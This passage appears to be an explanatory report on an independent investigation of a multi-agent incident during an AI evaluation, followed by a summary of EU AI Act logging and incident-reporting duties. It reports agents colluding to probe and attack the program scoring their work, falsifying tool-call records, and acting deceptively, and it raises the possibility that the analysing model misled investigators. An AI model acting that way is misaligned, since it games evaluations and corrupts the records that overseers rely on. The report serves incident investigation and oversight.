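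The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A timestamp on every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol:

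1. The model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. Another copy read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read selected passages and checked some of the claims.

They did this for 12 kinds of behaviour. They also had the model match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could trace a request or discovery from one agent to the next. METR estimates the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. For an incident of this size, reading the records probably costs far more than storing them.

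### How sure the investigators were

The evidence on motives comes mostly from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could label an agent with several motives. According to its labels, 97 agents wanted to learn about or access the program that would score their work, 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The model ranked the scoring program as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

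METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scoring program rather than stealing answers. More answers would have been of little use to the agents. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

The percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion. The investigators did not check the labels in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also rely on what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reasons may be incomplete or wrong.

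The model that analysed the transcripts made mistakes too. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, invented differences between two datasets, and described one agent's malicious and deceptive action too charitably. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and METR's investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system for improving coding agents that keeps the original traces alongside a model's reports on them, so that later agents can check the reports' claims. METR's investigators also had the original transcripts, but the model's analysis was difficult to check because it ran to more than a thousand pages.

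At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier search had missed it. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Zhu and colleagues call for verifiable logging in multi-agent systems, and this incident strongly supports their case. A system should save its logs where the agents can't change them, and record what a tool did separately from what the agent received.

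The investigation explains less about causes. METR reports that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the benchmark's makers estimate 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. A good test of this explanation would be to give similar agents only solvable tasks and see whether they still cheated. The investigators couldn't do this with the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

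Naming one responsible agent would not help much here. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, but that agent was not one of the attack's main coordinators. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. Removing one coordinator would probably not have prevented this, but better isolation between the agents might have.

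The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover both questions and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the same kind of access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators have.

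### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging, monitoring and incident reports for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. A team of agents that writes ordinary sales reports would not normally count as high-risk.

| Article | Main duty | Does it require a causal explanation? |
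|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime | No |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant | Not explicitly, though the analysis may need one |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action | Only partly |

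Article 12 requires enough logging to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it does not specify which records to keep. A log could probably comply without containing every prompt or message between agents. Other articles require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a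 widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

The causal link concerns the system as a whole, so a provider could establish that a team of agents caused a wrongful rejection without knowing which agent was at fault. The investigation that follows must include a risk assessment and corrective action. In practice, choosing the right correction will often require a causal explanation, but the article doesn't prescribe a method such as failure attribution or counterfactual reruns.

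These duties are unlikely to have much practical effect yet. The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even if Article 73 had already applied, it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the agents were in an internal evaluation and were not a high-risk system on the EU market.

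Under Article 73, providers will have to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. A developer who tests new prompts after a serious incident should therefore work on a copy and preserve the version that failed, along with its logs.
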